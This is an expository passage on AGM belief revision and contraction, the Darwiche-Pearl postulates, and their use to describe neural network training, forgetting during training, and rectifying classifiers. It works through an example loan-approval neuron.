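In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief change, known as AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on the connection between belief change and "if" sentences. Each of AGM's three operations takes a belief set K and a sentence φ and returns a new belief set.

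| Operation | Effect on the belief set | Effect on the accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, K + φ | adds φ and what follows, removes nothing | removes those that violate φ |
| Revision, K * φ | adds φ and removes whatever would conflict with it | as above, unless none would be left; then replaces them with other inputs that satisfy φ |
| Contraction, K ÷ φ | removes φ, adds nothing | adds one or more that violate φ |

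A lender who adds the rule "no loans after a default" expands the example neuron's belief set by not-C, which leaves the inputs 100, 010 and 110. Every accepted applicant has an income or a house, so expanding the set by "not-A and not-B" instead leaves no inputs, a conflict that revision is designed to handle.

The table also shows that a lender who wants to approve more people needs contraction, although "adding" approvals sounds like adding beliefs.

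### The AGM postulates

AGM does not prescribe a single way to revise or contract. It gives postulates that any rational method should satisfy. Konieczny, in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, traces those for revision to three principles: accept the new information, stay consistent, and change as little as possible. The eight postulates for revision amount to the following:

- The result is again a belief set.
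- It contains the new sentence: φ ∈ K * φ.
- If φ is consistent with K, revision is just expansion: K * φ = K + φ. (This combines two postulates.)
- The result is consistent unless φ itself is contradictory.
- Equivalent sentences lead to the same result.
- If ψ is consistent with K * φ, then revising by "φ and ψ" gives (K * φ) + ψ. (This also combines two.)

Contraction also has eight postulates. Removing φ from K gives a belief set contained in K. This set does not contain φ unless φ is a tautology, and it equals K if φ was not in K. Removing equivalent sentences again gives the same result. Two postulates concern conjunctions. A belief that remains after removing φ alone and after removing ψ alone also remains after removing "φ and ψ". If removing "φ and ψ" removes φ, then every belief that remains would also remain after removing φ alone.

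The last postulate, Recovery, requires that we get all our old beliefs back if we remove φ and then add it again: K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ. It is the most disputed postulate. In an example from the encyclopedia, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The book turns out to be a novel, so the reader gives up even the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. By Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, which is absurd.

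The objection is weaker for classifiers because it depends on the reader's grounds for the beliefs, and a truth table contains no grounds. In terms of accepted inputs, Recovery only means that contraction adds no input that satisfies φ, so restoring φ removes exactly the inputs that were added.

The two operations are closely linked. To revise by φ, we can first give up its negation and then add φ:

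K * φ = (K ÷ not-φ) + φ.

This equation is known as the Levi identity.

### Revision selects the most plausible worlds

The postulates leave many possible results open. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed what a method must add to them, which is a plausibility ordering. This is a ranking of all worlds, with ties allowed, in which the worlds of K share first place. Their theorem states that a method of revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when every belief set has such an ordering and

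worlds of K * φ = the most plausible worlds in which φ is true.

Such a method satisfies the postulates. If some worlds of K satisfy φ, they are the most plausible φ-worlds, so revision reduces to expansion. If none do, there is still a most plausible φ-world, so the result is consistent. If some of the most plausible φ-worlds also satisfy ψ, they are the most plausible worlds for "φ and ψ". More surprisingly, every method that satisfies the postulates comes from an ordering.

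Contraction has a parallel result:

worlds of K ÷ φ = the worlds of K, plus the most plausible worlds in which φ is false.

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, complain that AGM gives little guidance on how to obtain the ordering from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is coNP-complete in general, so it can be infeasible for large applications even when we have an ordering.

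### Two operators on the example neuron

Two well-known operators avoid the first problem by computing the ordering from the belief set itself. Full-meet belief change treats all worlds outside K as equally plausible. Dalal's method ranks a world by the number of variables we must change to reach the nearest world of K. For a rejected input, this number is the robustness of the rejection, so the most robustly rejected inputs are the least plausible.

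| Worlds | Full-meet | Dalal |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 010, 110, 111 (accepted) | first | distance 0 |
| 000, 011, 101 | tied for second | distance 1 |
| 001 | tied for second | distance 2 |

Revising by "not-A and not-B" leaves two candidate worlds, 000 and 001. Full-meet revision ranks them equally, so it keeps both. Dalal's method keeps only 000, because it is one change away from the accepted input 100, while 001 is at least two changes away from every accepted input.

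Full-meet revision thus keeps only the new sentence and its consequences whenever the new sentence conflicts with the old beliefs. Hans Rott calls such revision "amnesic". Dalal's method must give up "A or B", but it keeps "A or not-C" and "B or not-C". It retains eight of the 16 original beliefs, while full-meet revision retains only four.

With Dalal's method, the revised classifier would approve only applicants who have no income, no house and no default, and would refuse everyone approved before. A lender who wants to approve some of these applicants as well as those approved before should contract by "A or B" instead.

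Contraction by "A or B" keeps the four accepted inputs and adds the most plausible inputs that violate "A or B". Dalal's method adds 000, giving "not-C or (A and B)", which approves everyone without a default and requires both an income and a house from everyone else. Full-meet contraction also adds 001, so the classifier still refuses only 011 and 101. An applicant with only a default now gets a loan, but one with a default and an income doesn't.

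A single neuron can compute Dalal's result by firing when A + B − 2C ≥ 0, but it cannot compute the full-meet result, because the two inputs that result refuses, 011 and 101, do not share an edge of the cube. Lowering the original neuron's threshold gives neither result. Its weighted sum is 0 for 000 and 0.10 for 101, so any threshold that admits 000 also admits 101, which both results refuse.

Contraction can also describe lowering the threshold to 0.07. The sentence "B or not-C" is false for inputs 001 and 101. Dalal's ordering ranks 101 ahead of 001, so contracting by this sentence adds only 101, the same input that the lower threshold adds.

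Dalal's distances are a poorer guide if the variables are the bits of a number, as with the shades of grey.

### The same beliefs with different priorities

Full-meet and Dalal's methods derive the ordering from the belief set, but two people with the same beliefs can reasonably respond to the same news differently if they prioritise those beliefs differently. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. They then learn that the party will oppose it. Abe's belief about Smith did not depend on the party, so he still expects her to vote for the subsidy. Bob believed that she would vote with her party, so he now expects her to vote against it.

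Networks can differ in this way too. The example neuron and the neuron that fires when A + B − C ≥ 1 have the same belief set, but they rank the rejected inputs differently by how close the weighted sums come to the threshold. For the example neuron, the order is 101, 000, 011, 001, with no ties. For the whole-number neuron, 101, 000 and 011 are tied ahead of 001, which is also Dalal's ordering. Revising by "C, and exactly one of A and B" therefore gives 101 under the first ordering and both 101 and 011 under the second. The weights can thus supply an ordering that the truth table does not determine, though this does not establish whether the ordering is a good one.

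After one revision, we need an ordering for the new belief set before we can revise it again. The AGM postulates do not require this ordering to be related to the old one. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore proposed revising an epistemic state, which includes the ordering as well as the belief set.

### The Darwiche-Pearl conditions

Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates for repeated revision. In terms of worlds, they restrict how the ordering may change when we revise by φ:

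1. Two worlds that both satisfy φ keep their relative order.
2. Two worlds that both violate φ keep their relative order.
3. If a world that satisfies φ was more plausible than one that violates it, it still is.
4. If a world that satisfies φ was at least as plausible as one that violates it, it still is.

Evidence for φ gives us no reason to reconsider how two worlds compare if φ is true in both or false in both, and it should never count against a world in which φ is true.

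Condition 2 corresponds to a postulate about contradictory news. If φ contradicts ψ, then

(K * ψ) * φ = K * φ.

Learning ψ and then learning something incompatible with it should leave us with the same beliefs as if we had never heard ψ.

We can test this by revising the example neuron's belief set by "A and C", either directly or after a revision by "not-A and not-B". The two sentences contradict each other, so the earlier revision should make no difference. "A and C" is true in 101 and 111. Of these, the neuron accepts only 111, so every AGM operator selects only 111 if we revise directly.

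| Operator | Result after the detour | Does it match the direct result, 111? |
|---|---|---|
| Full-meet | 101 and 111 | no |
| Dalal | 101 | no |
| Lexicographic, starting from Dalal's ordering | 111 | yes |

Full-meet revision fails because it loses earlier distinctions between worlds. After the first step, 000 and 001 rank first and all other worlds are tied, including 111, which the neuron originally accepted, and 101, which it rejected. Aravanis proves in the same way, with a two-variable example, that full-meet revision is incompatible with the Darwiche-Pearl approach.

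Dalal's method fails for a different reason. The first step leaves only world 000, and the method then remeasures all distances from it. World 101 differs from 000 in two positions and 111 differs in three, so their order is reversed. A method can therefore make sensible single belief changes and still behave badly when repeated.

### Lexicographic revision and moderate contraction

Lexicographic revision, proposed by Abhaya Nayak and colleagues, satisfies all four conditions. It moves every world that satisfies φ ahead of every world that violates it and keeps the old order within each group. Its counterpart, moderate contraction, puts the worlds of K and the most plausible worlds that violate φ first, and these determine the new belief set. The other worlds that violate φ come next, followed by the remaining worlds that satisfy it, with the old order kept within each of these last two groups.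 Moderate contraction satisfies the version of the Darwiche-Pearl conditions that Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez adapted to contraction.

The table shows what happens to the example neuron if we start from Dalal's ordering.

| Place | At the start | After lexicographic revision by "not-A and not-B" | After moderate contraction by "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 010, 110, 111 | 000 | 100, 010, 110, 111, 000 |
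| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 001 | 001 |
| 3 | 001 | 100, 010, 110, 111 | 011, 101 |
| 4 | | 011, 101 | |

In the middle column, 111 is still ahead of 101, and this is why the detour did no harm.

Lexicographic revision gives great weight to the latest information. After one revision, world 001 goes from the least plausible of all to more plausible than every input that the neuron used to accept. The Darwiche-Pearl conditions would also allow a gentler reordering. In support of the lexicographic method, Aravanis cites Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, who showed that, under suitable assumptions, it can find the truth whenever any learning method can, whereas minimal revision, a more conservative method, cannot always do so. Aravanis uses lexicographic revision and moderate contraction to describe how a network changes during training.

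### Beliefs in the states of a network

Gärdenfors had also worked on an earlier attempt to connect neural networks with the logic of belief. In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) studied networks whose neurons influence one another in both directions until their activity settles. They kept the weights fixed, so beliefs changed with the input rather than through training.

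In their approach, we hold some neurons active as input, let the network settle, and read the other active neurons as conclusions. In one of their examples, neuron 2 excites neuron 3, and neuron 4 inhibits neuron 3 more strongly. If we activate neurons 1 and 2, neuron 3 becomes active too. If we also activate neuron 4, neuron 3 stays inactive. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when an additional fact can remove a conclusion, as it does here. This can never happen in ordinary logic, but we reason this way when we conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin.

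These inferences satisfy several standard postulates. The input is always among the conclusions, for instance, and two separate conclusions can be combined. Another important postulate requires that if two inputs each lead to the other, they have the same conclusions. Balkenius and Gärdenfors found a network of four neurons that violates it:

- Neurons 1 and 4 excite each other, so each leads to the other.
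- Neuron 1 also excites neuron 2, and neuron 4 also excites neuron 3.
- Neurons 2 and 3 inhibit each other so strongly that whichever becomes active first shuts out the other.

Starting from neuron 1 leads to the conclusion 2, and starting from neuron 4 leads to 3. In simulations, the postulate held for networks whose inputs combine differently, so that one input can never completely block another, but this was not proved. *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (Blutner, 2004) studied the same reading of network activity using methods from algebraic semantics.

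Beliefs of this kind are closer to what people ordinarily mean by "belief" because they concern the case at hand. But the approach is of little use for the example neuron because its input is always complete, leaving nothing to fill in.

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a general definition that covers many ways of reading a network as logic. To use it, we choose a map from the network's states to sets of worlds and a way of combining these sets, usually union or intersection. We apply the map only to the states the network ends up in. In a later example by d'Avila Garcez and Odense, a network with two neurons, A and B, always ends up alternating between "both on" and "both off". The union of these two worlds gives the belief "A if and only if B".

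The intersection would be empty because no world fits both states. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a network with an empty set of worlds as having no beliefs, but in AGM an empty set means believing everything.

The choice of map raises the problem of swapped labels again, in a more general form. If we read 0 as true and 1 as false, a neuron that computed "A or B" now computes "A and B". d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this freedom to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, with a suitable coding, the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar. They want to allow only maps that relate meaningfully to the data, but note that nobody has yet found general criteria for this. Such criteria might not settle the loan example, because "1 means approval" and "1 means refusal" are equally natural.

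Their treatment of feed-forward networks offers a better solution. The relevant states are pairs of an input and its output, so the output gets a variable of its own. If Y means "approved", the example neuron's belief set has eight worlds, one for each input, and its content is

Y if and only if at least two of A, B and not-C are true.

If we code refusal as 1 instead, the new output variable means not-Y, and the sentence still means the same thing about applicants. A program that refuses everyone believes not-Y, one that approves everyone believes Y, and both beliefs are consistent.

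But this version is harder to change with the AGM operations. Suppose we contract by "if not-A, not-B and C, then not-Y" because we no longer want to require refusing 001. Contraction adds the world in which 001 is approved but keeps the one in which it is refused. The result no longer gives 001 a single label, so it does not describe a classifier.

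## Training described as a sequence of revisions and contractions

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, runs the network on labelled examples and measures the error with a number called the loss. For each weight and bias, it calculates whether raising or lowering the value would reduce the loss. It then adjusts all the values slightly in those directions and repeats the process. Many of these updates leave every yes/no output unchanged. The others change the set of accepted inputs, and therefore the belief set.

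Aravanis uses belief change operations to describe the step from an old belief set K₁ to a new one, K₂. Two papers from 2025 develop this idea. *Towards Machine Learning as AGM-Style Belief Change* uses full-meet revision and contraction. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* replaces them with lexicographic revision and moderate contraction, which satisfy the Darwiche-Pearl conditions.

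### Two sentences for every update

By the theorem of the first paper, every update has two sentences, φ₁ and φ₂, such that

K₂ = (K₁ * φ₁) ÷ φ₂,

where both operations are full-meet. The second paper shows how to construct the sentences. If the old and new networks accept at least one input in common, we proceed as follows:

1. Choose φ₁ so that it is true exactly in the inputs that both networks accept. It is consistent with K₁, so revision is just expansion and removes the inputs that the new network rejects.
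2. Choose φ₂ so that it is false exactly in the inputs that only the new network accepts. Full-meet contraction treats all rejected inputs as equally plausible, so it adds all of these at once.

If the networks have no accepted input in common, φ₁ is true for exactly the inputs that the new network accepts. Since φ₁ contradicts K₁, full-meet revision keeps only φ₁ and its consequences, which gives K₂. We take φ₂ to be a tautology, since contracting by a tautology changes nothing.

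The table applies the construction to three changes of the example neuron, which accepts 100, 010, 110 and 111.

| New function | Accepted before and after | Revise by φ₁ | Contract by φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered to 0.07, which adds 101 | 100, 010, 110, 111 | at least two of A, B and not-C | not-A or B or not-C |
| "Exclusive or" of A and B | 100, 010 | not-C, and exactly one of A and B | if C, then A and B have the same value |
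| All labels swapped | none | at most one of A, B and not-C | a tautology |

In the first row, the neuron's formula already implies φ₁, so only the contraction has an effect. In the second row, the revision removes 110 and 111, and the contraction adds 011 and 101.

### Why the first theorem fits any change

No single neuron can compute "exclusive or", so no update could turn the example neuron into the function in the second row. The construction still works because it uses only the two sets of accepted inputs, not the weights, labels or loss. One revision and one contraction would also describe replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, or switching to a network trained for a different task.

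The theorem therefore lets us describe what an update did, but it doesn't rule out any training run. We also can't use it to predict the next update, because we need K₂ to find the two sentences.

Aravanis interprets the sentences more ambitiously, as "epistemic surrogates of the training signal", meaning logical corrections that come from the labels. The construction gives little support for this, because an update made to correct one example usually changes the output on other inputs, including inputs with no label in the training data, and φ₁ and φ₂ have to cover all of these changes. Aravanis leaves the exact relationship between the sentences and the training data to future work.

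### Condition (SD) and single changes of label

The second theorem assumes that training approaches its final function in an orderly way. For each stage of training, take the set of inputs on which the network's output differs from its final output. Condition (SD) requires each of these sets to contain all the later ones:

D₁ ⊇ D₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Dₙ,

where Dₙ, the set for the final stage, is empty.

Condition (SD) holds exactly when no input changes its label more than once. Suppose (SD) holds. Once an input has its final label, it is outside that stage's set and therefore outside all later sets, so it keeps that label until the end. Before it first reached that label, it could only have had the other one, so it changed at most once. Conversely, suppose no input changes more than once. An input that changes once belongs to every set before the change and to none afterwards, and an input that never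 changes belongs to none, so the sets are nested.

(SD) is stronger than the condition in the first paper, which required only that the number of disagreements with the final function never rise. Aravanis derived that weaker condition from assumptions about steadily falling loss. Suppose a network first disagrees with its final function on inputs 000 and 001, and later only on 011. The number of disagreements falls from two to one, but (SD) fails because the network's label for 011 was already the final one and then changed.

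Whether (SD) holds can depend on the training method. Suppose we train a single neuron on all eight inputs of the example function, starting with every weight and the bias at zero. With a sigmoid output, a cut-off of 0.5 and backpropagation over all eight inputs at once, at a step size of 0.1, two updates are enough:

| | Weights of A, B, C | Bias | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | all eight |
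| After update 1 | 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 | 0 | all except 001 |
| After update 2 | 0.19, 0.19, −0.20 | −0.01 | 100, 010, 110, 111 |

No input changes twice, so (SD) holds.

The perceptron rule, an older method for single neurons, corrects one error at a time. If the neuron wrongly rejects an input, we add 1 to the bias and to the weight of every input variable that is 1. If it wrongly accepts an input, we subtract 1 instead. Suppose the neuron accepts an input when its total is above zero, and we go through the inputs in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on. The first error is on 010, and after we correct it the neuron accepts all eight inputs. The next error is on 011, and after we correct that the neuron rejects all eight. The neuron's output on 010 has now changed twice and must change again before the neuron is right, so (SD) fails after two updates.

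For a single neuron, the path the weights take during training explains the difference between the two runs. The weighted sum for an input changes in proportion to the weights. If the weights and bias move along a straight line without turning back, each sum rises or falls steadily relative to the threshold and crosses it at most once. The path was almost straight in the first run but went back and forth in the second. With hidden layers, the output is no longer proportional to the weights, so it can cross the threshold more than once even when the path is straight.

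Aravanis describes (SD) as "often observed" in practice and does not claim that it always holds. The paper's explanation is that modern training techniques, such as momentum and learning-rate schedules, make convergence smoother and more direct. This fits the straight-line argument, although momentum can also make weights overshoot and swing back.

A change of belief can be gradual without satisfying (SD). In one of Aravanis's examples, an agent with four variables starts by accepting only the world 0000 and ends by accepting only 1111. Dalal's ordering suggests a path through worlds with one 1, then two, then three, so that the accepted worlds get closer to 1111 at each stage. But if the agent accepts a world such as 1000 along the way, that world goes from rejected to accepted and back to rejected.

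### One pair of operators for a whole run

By the second theorem, if a training run satisfies (SD), a single lexicographic revision operator and a single moderate contraction operator describe all its updates, with one revision and one contraction for each. The sentences are the same as before, but the plausibility ordering now carries over from one update to the next, whereas full-meet change makes all rejected inputs equally plausible again after every operation.

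Aravanis illustrates this with five unnamed worlds. The same pattern fits a training run that ends with the example neuron's function. Suppose the network first accepts only 001, then only 110 and 111, and finally 100, 010, 110 and 111. No input switches between accepted and rejected more than once. The proof starts from an ordering in which all rejected inputs are tied.

| Place | At the start | After the first update | After the second update |
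|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 110, 111 | 100, 010, 110, 111 |
| 2 | the other seven | 001 | 001 |
| 3 | | 000, 010, 011, 100, 101 | 000, 011, 101 |

The first update is a revision by "A and B". In the second update, φ₁ is "A and B" again, so revising by it changes nothing. The formula φ₂ is false only for the inputs 100 and 010, which are tied, so contracting by φ₂ adds both.

The proof relies on such ties. Contraction adds only the most plausible inputs where φ₂ is false, so if 100 had ranked ahead of 010, it would have added only 100. Under (SD), a newly accepted input has never been accepted before, since otherwise it would have changed at least twice. Inputs the network has never accepted stay tied throughout the run, so one contraction can add any group of them.

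The theorem needs (SD) only because it limits each update to one contraction. If we allow several, we can reach any new function that accepts at least one input. We first revise by a sentence that is true only in one of its accepted inputs, then contract repeatedly, each time by a sentence that is false only in one of the others. Each operation has only one candidate input, so the ordering makes no difference. Lexicographic revision and moderate contraction can therefore describe any sequence of such functions, including one produced by random resets. A failure of (SD) doesn't show that training is incompatible with the Darwiche-Pearl conditions, while its holding shows only that a shorter description is available.

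The ordering also need not resemble anything in the network. In the last column of the table, 001 is the most plausible rejected input because the network accepted it at the start, but the example neuron's weighted sums rank it last. The proof starts from a convenient ordering and the operators determine the rest, without using the network's scores at any point.

### What the two experiments checked

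Aravanis trained two networks to illustrate (SD). For the first, which learned "at least two of three inputs" from the complete truth table, the paper lists four successive functions:

| Stage | Function | Disagreements with the final function | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always accept | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 50% |
| 2 | X₁ or X₂ or X₃ | 001, 010, 100 | 62.5% |
| 3 | X₁ or X₂ | 010, 100 | 75% |
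| 4 | at least two of three | none | 100% |

The disagreements are nested, so the four stages satisfy (SD), which we can check completely because there are only eight inputs. Training only removes inputs from the set the network accepts, so every step is an expansion and the contraction changes nothing. All AGM revision operators give the same result in such cases, so we can't use the example to show that lexicographic revision describes training better than full-meet revision.

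The second was the 100-pixel network for telling handwritten 0s from 1s, which had ten hidden ReLUs. Over five stages, its accuracy on the 30 training images rose from 43.33% (13 images) to 56.67%, 70%, 86.67% and finally 96.67% (29 images). The paper shows the outputs for three of these images. The network was right about one and wrong about another at every stage, and its answer for the third changed from wrong to right at the fourth stage.

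Aravanis states that the experiment confirms (SD) for this network's belief sets. However, these belief sets depend on all 2^100 possible images. Checking each one at a billion images per second would take about 40 trillion years, and the paper describes no other method of accounting for them. The reported results concern the training images, so they support (SD) for at most 30 inputs.

A solver could probably settle the question. It would look for an image on which the first stage agrees with the final network but the second stage does not, then do the same for stages two and three and for stages three and four. Each search involves three small networks with 30 hidden ReLUs in total, fewer than in some of the networks for which solvers have found sufficient reasons. If it found that no such image exists for any pair, (SD) would hold for the five recorded stages on every possible image, though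 not necessarily for the updates between them. Trying random images would be even easier, and a single counterexample would refute the claim.

### Inputs that networks learn and then forget

Larger experiments show that a network's output for an input often changes more than once during training. If the network starts out wrong about an image, learns it and then gets it wrong again, its output for that image has changed twice. For ten classes, Aravanis gives each class its own yes/no output, so the "3" output for an image of a 3 also changes whenever the network goes from wrong to right or back.

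In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgets training examples. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up in training. This misses any changes in between, so their counts are lower bounds. On MNIST, the network learned 91.7% of the 60,000 training images and never forgot them in any of five runs. The share was 75.3% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of all images in the same way, and 31.3% for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

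To see how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues also applied random updates, made by shuffling the real ones. Under these, the network forgot each example at most twice, and usually never. Under the real updates, the number of times it forgot each example was similar from one run to another, with an average correlation of 89.2%. Forgetting therefore depends largely on the example. When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the network forgot every mislabelled image at least once or never learned it. So thirty clean images of two digits are an easy case for (SD).

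Later work found forgetting on new data as well. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, define the forget fraction of a training stage as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at that stage but wrongly at the end. This loss can be invisible in the overall accuracy, because

final accuracy = earlier accuracy + newly learned share − forget fraction.

If a network's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, it may have learned 12% of the images and forgotten 4%. Stern and colleagues found some forgetting in every setting they tried, including convolutional networks and transformers on three image datasets. On ImageNet, larger networks forgot more, although their accuracy was about the same. Many of the forgotten images had been classified correctly for much of the training, so the forgetting was not just a brief fluctuation.

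The researchers also recovered some of what the networks had lost. Combining the final network's predictions with those from earlier stages of training raised accuracy on the TinyImageNet dataset from 65.30% to 68.33%. A new network of the original size, trained to imitate the combination, reached 69.96%.

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of benchmark questions that a language model answered correctly at some point during fine-tuning but wrongly at the end. They saved eight versions of each model during reinforcement learning, and applied the same test to models trained on worked solutions.

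| Benchmark | Right at some stage, wrong at the end |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.4–29.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.0–19.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.9–56.1% |

The figures for GPQA-Diamond probably overstate the forgetting. Its questions have four answer options, so a model guessing at random each time would have about a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the other two benchmarks, which mostly require a worked-out answer. A model may also have answered some questions correctly before fine-tuning and lost those answers only once, which (SD) allows. Still, up to 32.3% of OlympiadBench questions went from right to wrong at least once during reinforcement learning, and individual answers often switched back and forth.

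None of these experiments used Aravanis's networks, so they don't show that (SD) failed there. But a single input that changes twice violates (SD), and up to 4,988 training images may change twice on MNIST, the dataset from which Aravanis took the digits. Measuring the share of inputs that change more than once would be more useful than checking whether (SD) holds exactly.

### Reading the ordering from the network

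The Darwiche-Pearl conditions would become a real test of training if we ranked the rejected inputs by the network's own scores, as we did for the example neuron, and compared the rankings before and after an update.

If the network rejects two inputs both before and after an update, then in Aravanis's construction φ₁ is false and φ₂ is true for both inputs. Under the conditions, neither the revision nor the contraction may then change the inputs' relative order.

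Two updates to the example neuron have the same effect on its truth table but differ in this respect. One lowers the threshold to 0.07. The other is a training step on input 101 with the label "accept", which adds 0.2 to the weights of A and C and lowers the threshold by 0.2. Both make the neuron accept 101 and leave its other outputs unchanged. The table shows each sum minus the threshold.

| Input | Before | After lowering the threshold to 0.07 | After the training step on 101 |
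|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | −0.42 | 0.03 (accepted) | 0.18 (accepted) |
| 000 | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| 011 | −0.62 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| 001 | −1.57 | −1.12 | −1.17 |

Lowering the threshold preserves the order of the remaining rejected inputs. The training step violates this prediction by putting 011 ahead of 000, because it made the earlier default, C, count less against all applicants, including those with input 011. Networks generalize from one example to others in this way, so we should expect many real updates to fail the test if φ₂ is false only in the newly accepted inputs.

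We can solve the problem by describing the training step as contraction by a broader sentence, "if C, then A and B", which is false in 001, 011 and 101. Input 101 has the highest score of the three, so contraction adds only 101, as required. The Darwiche-Pearl conditions for contraction allow inputs in which the sentence is false to move ahead of those in which it is true, so 011 may overtake 000. The other comparisons also satisfy the conditions. This description is also more informative, because it identifies the rule that the neuron no longer follows, namely that anyone with a default needs both an income and a house.

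The step is not a moderate contraction, though, because that would also put 001 ahead of 000, and 001 remains far behind. The scores can thus distinguish between operators that give the same belief set.

To test a larger network, we could sample pairs of rejected inputs before and after each update and count how often the conditions are violated. We would have to decide beforehand how to choose the sentence from the training example, because a sentence chosen afterwards could be made to fit. Shuffled updates, like those Toneva and colleagues used, would be the baseline. If real updates violated the conditions much less often than shuffled ones, we would learn something about training from belief change that does not follow from the two theorems.

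### Which revision policies reach the truth

The Darwiche-Pearl conditions concern whether a change of belief is reasonable, not whether the resulting beliefs are true. As Aravanis notes, work in learning theory suggests that the choice of revision policy also affects whether beliefs end up true.

Kevin Kelly showed in 1998 that what a revision method can learn depends strongly on its details. The later result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets favouring lexicographic over minimal revision assumes that the learner eventually observes every relevant truth, and it allows starting orderings that the standard theory excludes. They also showed that lexicographic revision can still learn whatever any method can if the learner receives finitely many false observations, all of which are later corrected. In *Who Is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025), Baccini and colleagues defended minimal revision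 by showing that it still succeeds in many situations, for instance when there are finitely many possibilities and the learner receives both positive and negative data.

We can't apply these results directly to a network's belief sets, because the inputs it accepts are not candidates for a single actual world that the learner tries to find. To use them, we have to let each world stand for a whole Boolean function. With three inputs, there are 256 candidate functions, and each labelled example is an observation that rules out half of them.

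If the learner starts with no preference among the 256 functions and every label is correct, all AGM operators do equally well. Each new label is consistent with the earlier ones, so revision is always expansion, and after eight labels only the correct function remains.

The choice of operator matters when labels can be wrong. Suppose the learner has seen seven correct labels for the example function, then receives the label "reject" for 111, and later the correct label, "accept". Full-meet revision goes back to all 128 functions that accept 111 and loses what it learned from the other seven labels. Lexicographic revision still ranks functions by how well they fit the earlier labels, so it immediately returns to the correct function. The guarantee no longer applies when wrong labels stay uncorrected, as they often do in real training data.

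A network usually has to generalize from a small share of the possible inputs, and the starting ordering matters more for this than the operator. Half of the functions that fit the data accept any given unlabeled input and half reject it, so a learner with no preferences can't predict the label. A learner that ranks simpler functions as more plausible can, and networks with random weights are already biased toward simple functions. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses belief change as the learning method rather than to describe a network's training.

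## Correcting a classifier by logical edits

Belief change can describe what training did to a classifier, and we can also use it to change a classifier on purpose. Suppose the lender's lawyers decide that nobody with an earlier default may get a loan. The example neuron breaks this rule only on input 111, so the lender wants to change that decision and keep the other seven.

### An applicant without a label

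To combine the rule with the classifier, we need a classification circuit, which is a formula over the input variables and one or more label variables that gives every input exactly one value for each label. The earlier formula with Y for "approved" is one:

Y if and only if at least two of A, B and not-C are true.

The lawyers' rule is "if C, then not-Y". It is consistent with the circuit, because the neuron already outputs not-Y for 001, 011 and 101. AGM revision therefore joins the two formulas with "and". This removes the world that pairs 111 with approval, but the circuit has no world that pairs 111 with refusal, so 111 has no label. The revised formula implies that nobody has an income, a house and a default, which is a claim about applicants rather than a lending decision.

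Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2021), in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, trace the problem to the fact that revision selects each world separately by its plausibility, while the requirement that every input have one label applies to the whole set of worlds.

Describing only the accepted inputs, as the earlier belief sets do, happens to work here but can fail for other classifiers. If a classifier accepts only 111, the right correction is to refuse everyone, because the rule is only about refusals. But revision by not-C has to leave at least one world, so the lender would have to start approving somebody without a default.

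Coste-Marquis and Marquis propose a different operation, rectification. It changes only the label of 111, from 1 to 0, so the neuron's new circuit is "Y if and only if not-C and (A or B)".

### The rectification postulates

Let T be the expert's knowledge. For each input, some label values may follow from T. The rule "if C, then not-Y", for instance, settles the label of every input with a default and leaves the others open. In these terms, the six postulates for rectification are as follows:

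- The result is again a classification circuit.
- If an input's labels already agree with everything T settles about that input, they stay the same.
- The new labels of every input agree with everything T settles about it.
- If T is contradictory, the classifier stays the same.
- Equivalent formulas lead to equivalent results.
- Variables other than the features and labels make no difference.

If T implies contradictory classifications for an input, it counts as giving none for that input. Suppose an experienced loan officer adds the rule "if A and B, then Y". This rule conflicts with the lawyers' rule for 111, so the neuron's original approval stands, which violates the lawyers' rule. A revision operator could not produce such a violation, because its result must always include the new information.

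Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that no rectification operator satisfies either this requirement or the one that revision must amount to joining the formulas with "and" whenever they are consistent with each other. Therefore, no rectification operator is a revision operator. No rectification operator is an update operator either, update being a form of belief change for cases where the world itself has changed.

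With several labels, the postulates allow more than one result. Suppose a second label, R, means "send to a human reviewer", and the new rule is "if C, then R". If the classifier sends nobody to a reviewer, every rectification operator must set R to true for applicants with a default, but it may also change their Y. An operator based on Dalal's method changes only R.

The postulates also leave some violations uncorrected. The rule "if C, then Y or R" does not determine either label on its own, so rectification does not change the outcome for an applicant with a default whom the classifier refuses without review. Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that a stricter third postulate would contradict the second, and they outline another family of operators that changes both postulates.

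### One result for two classes

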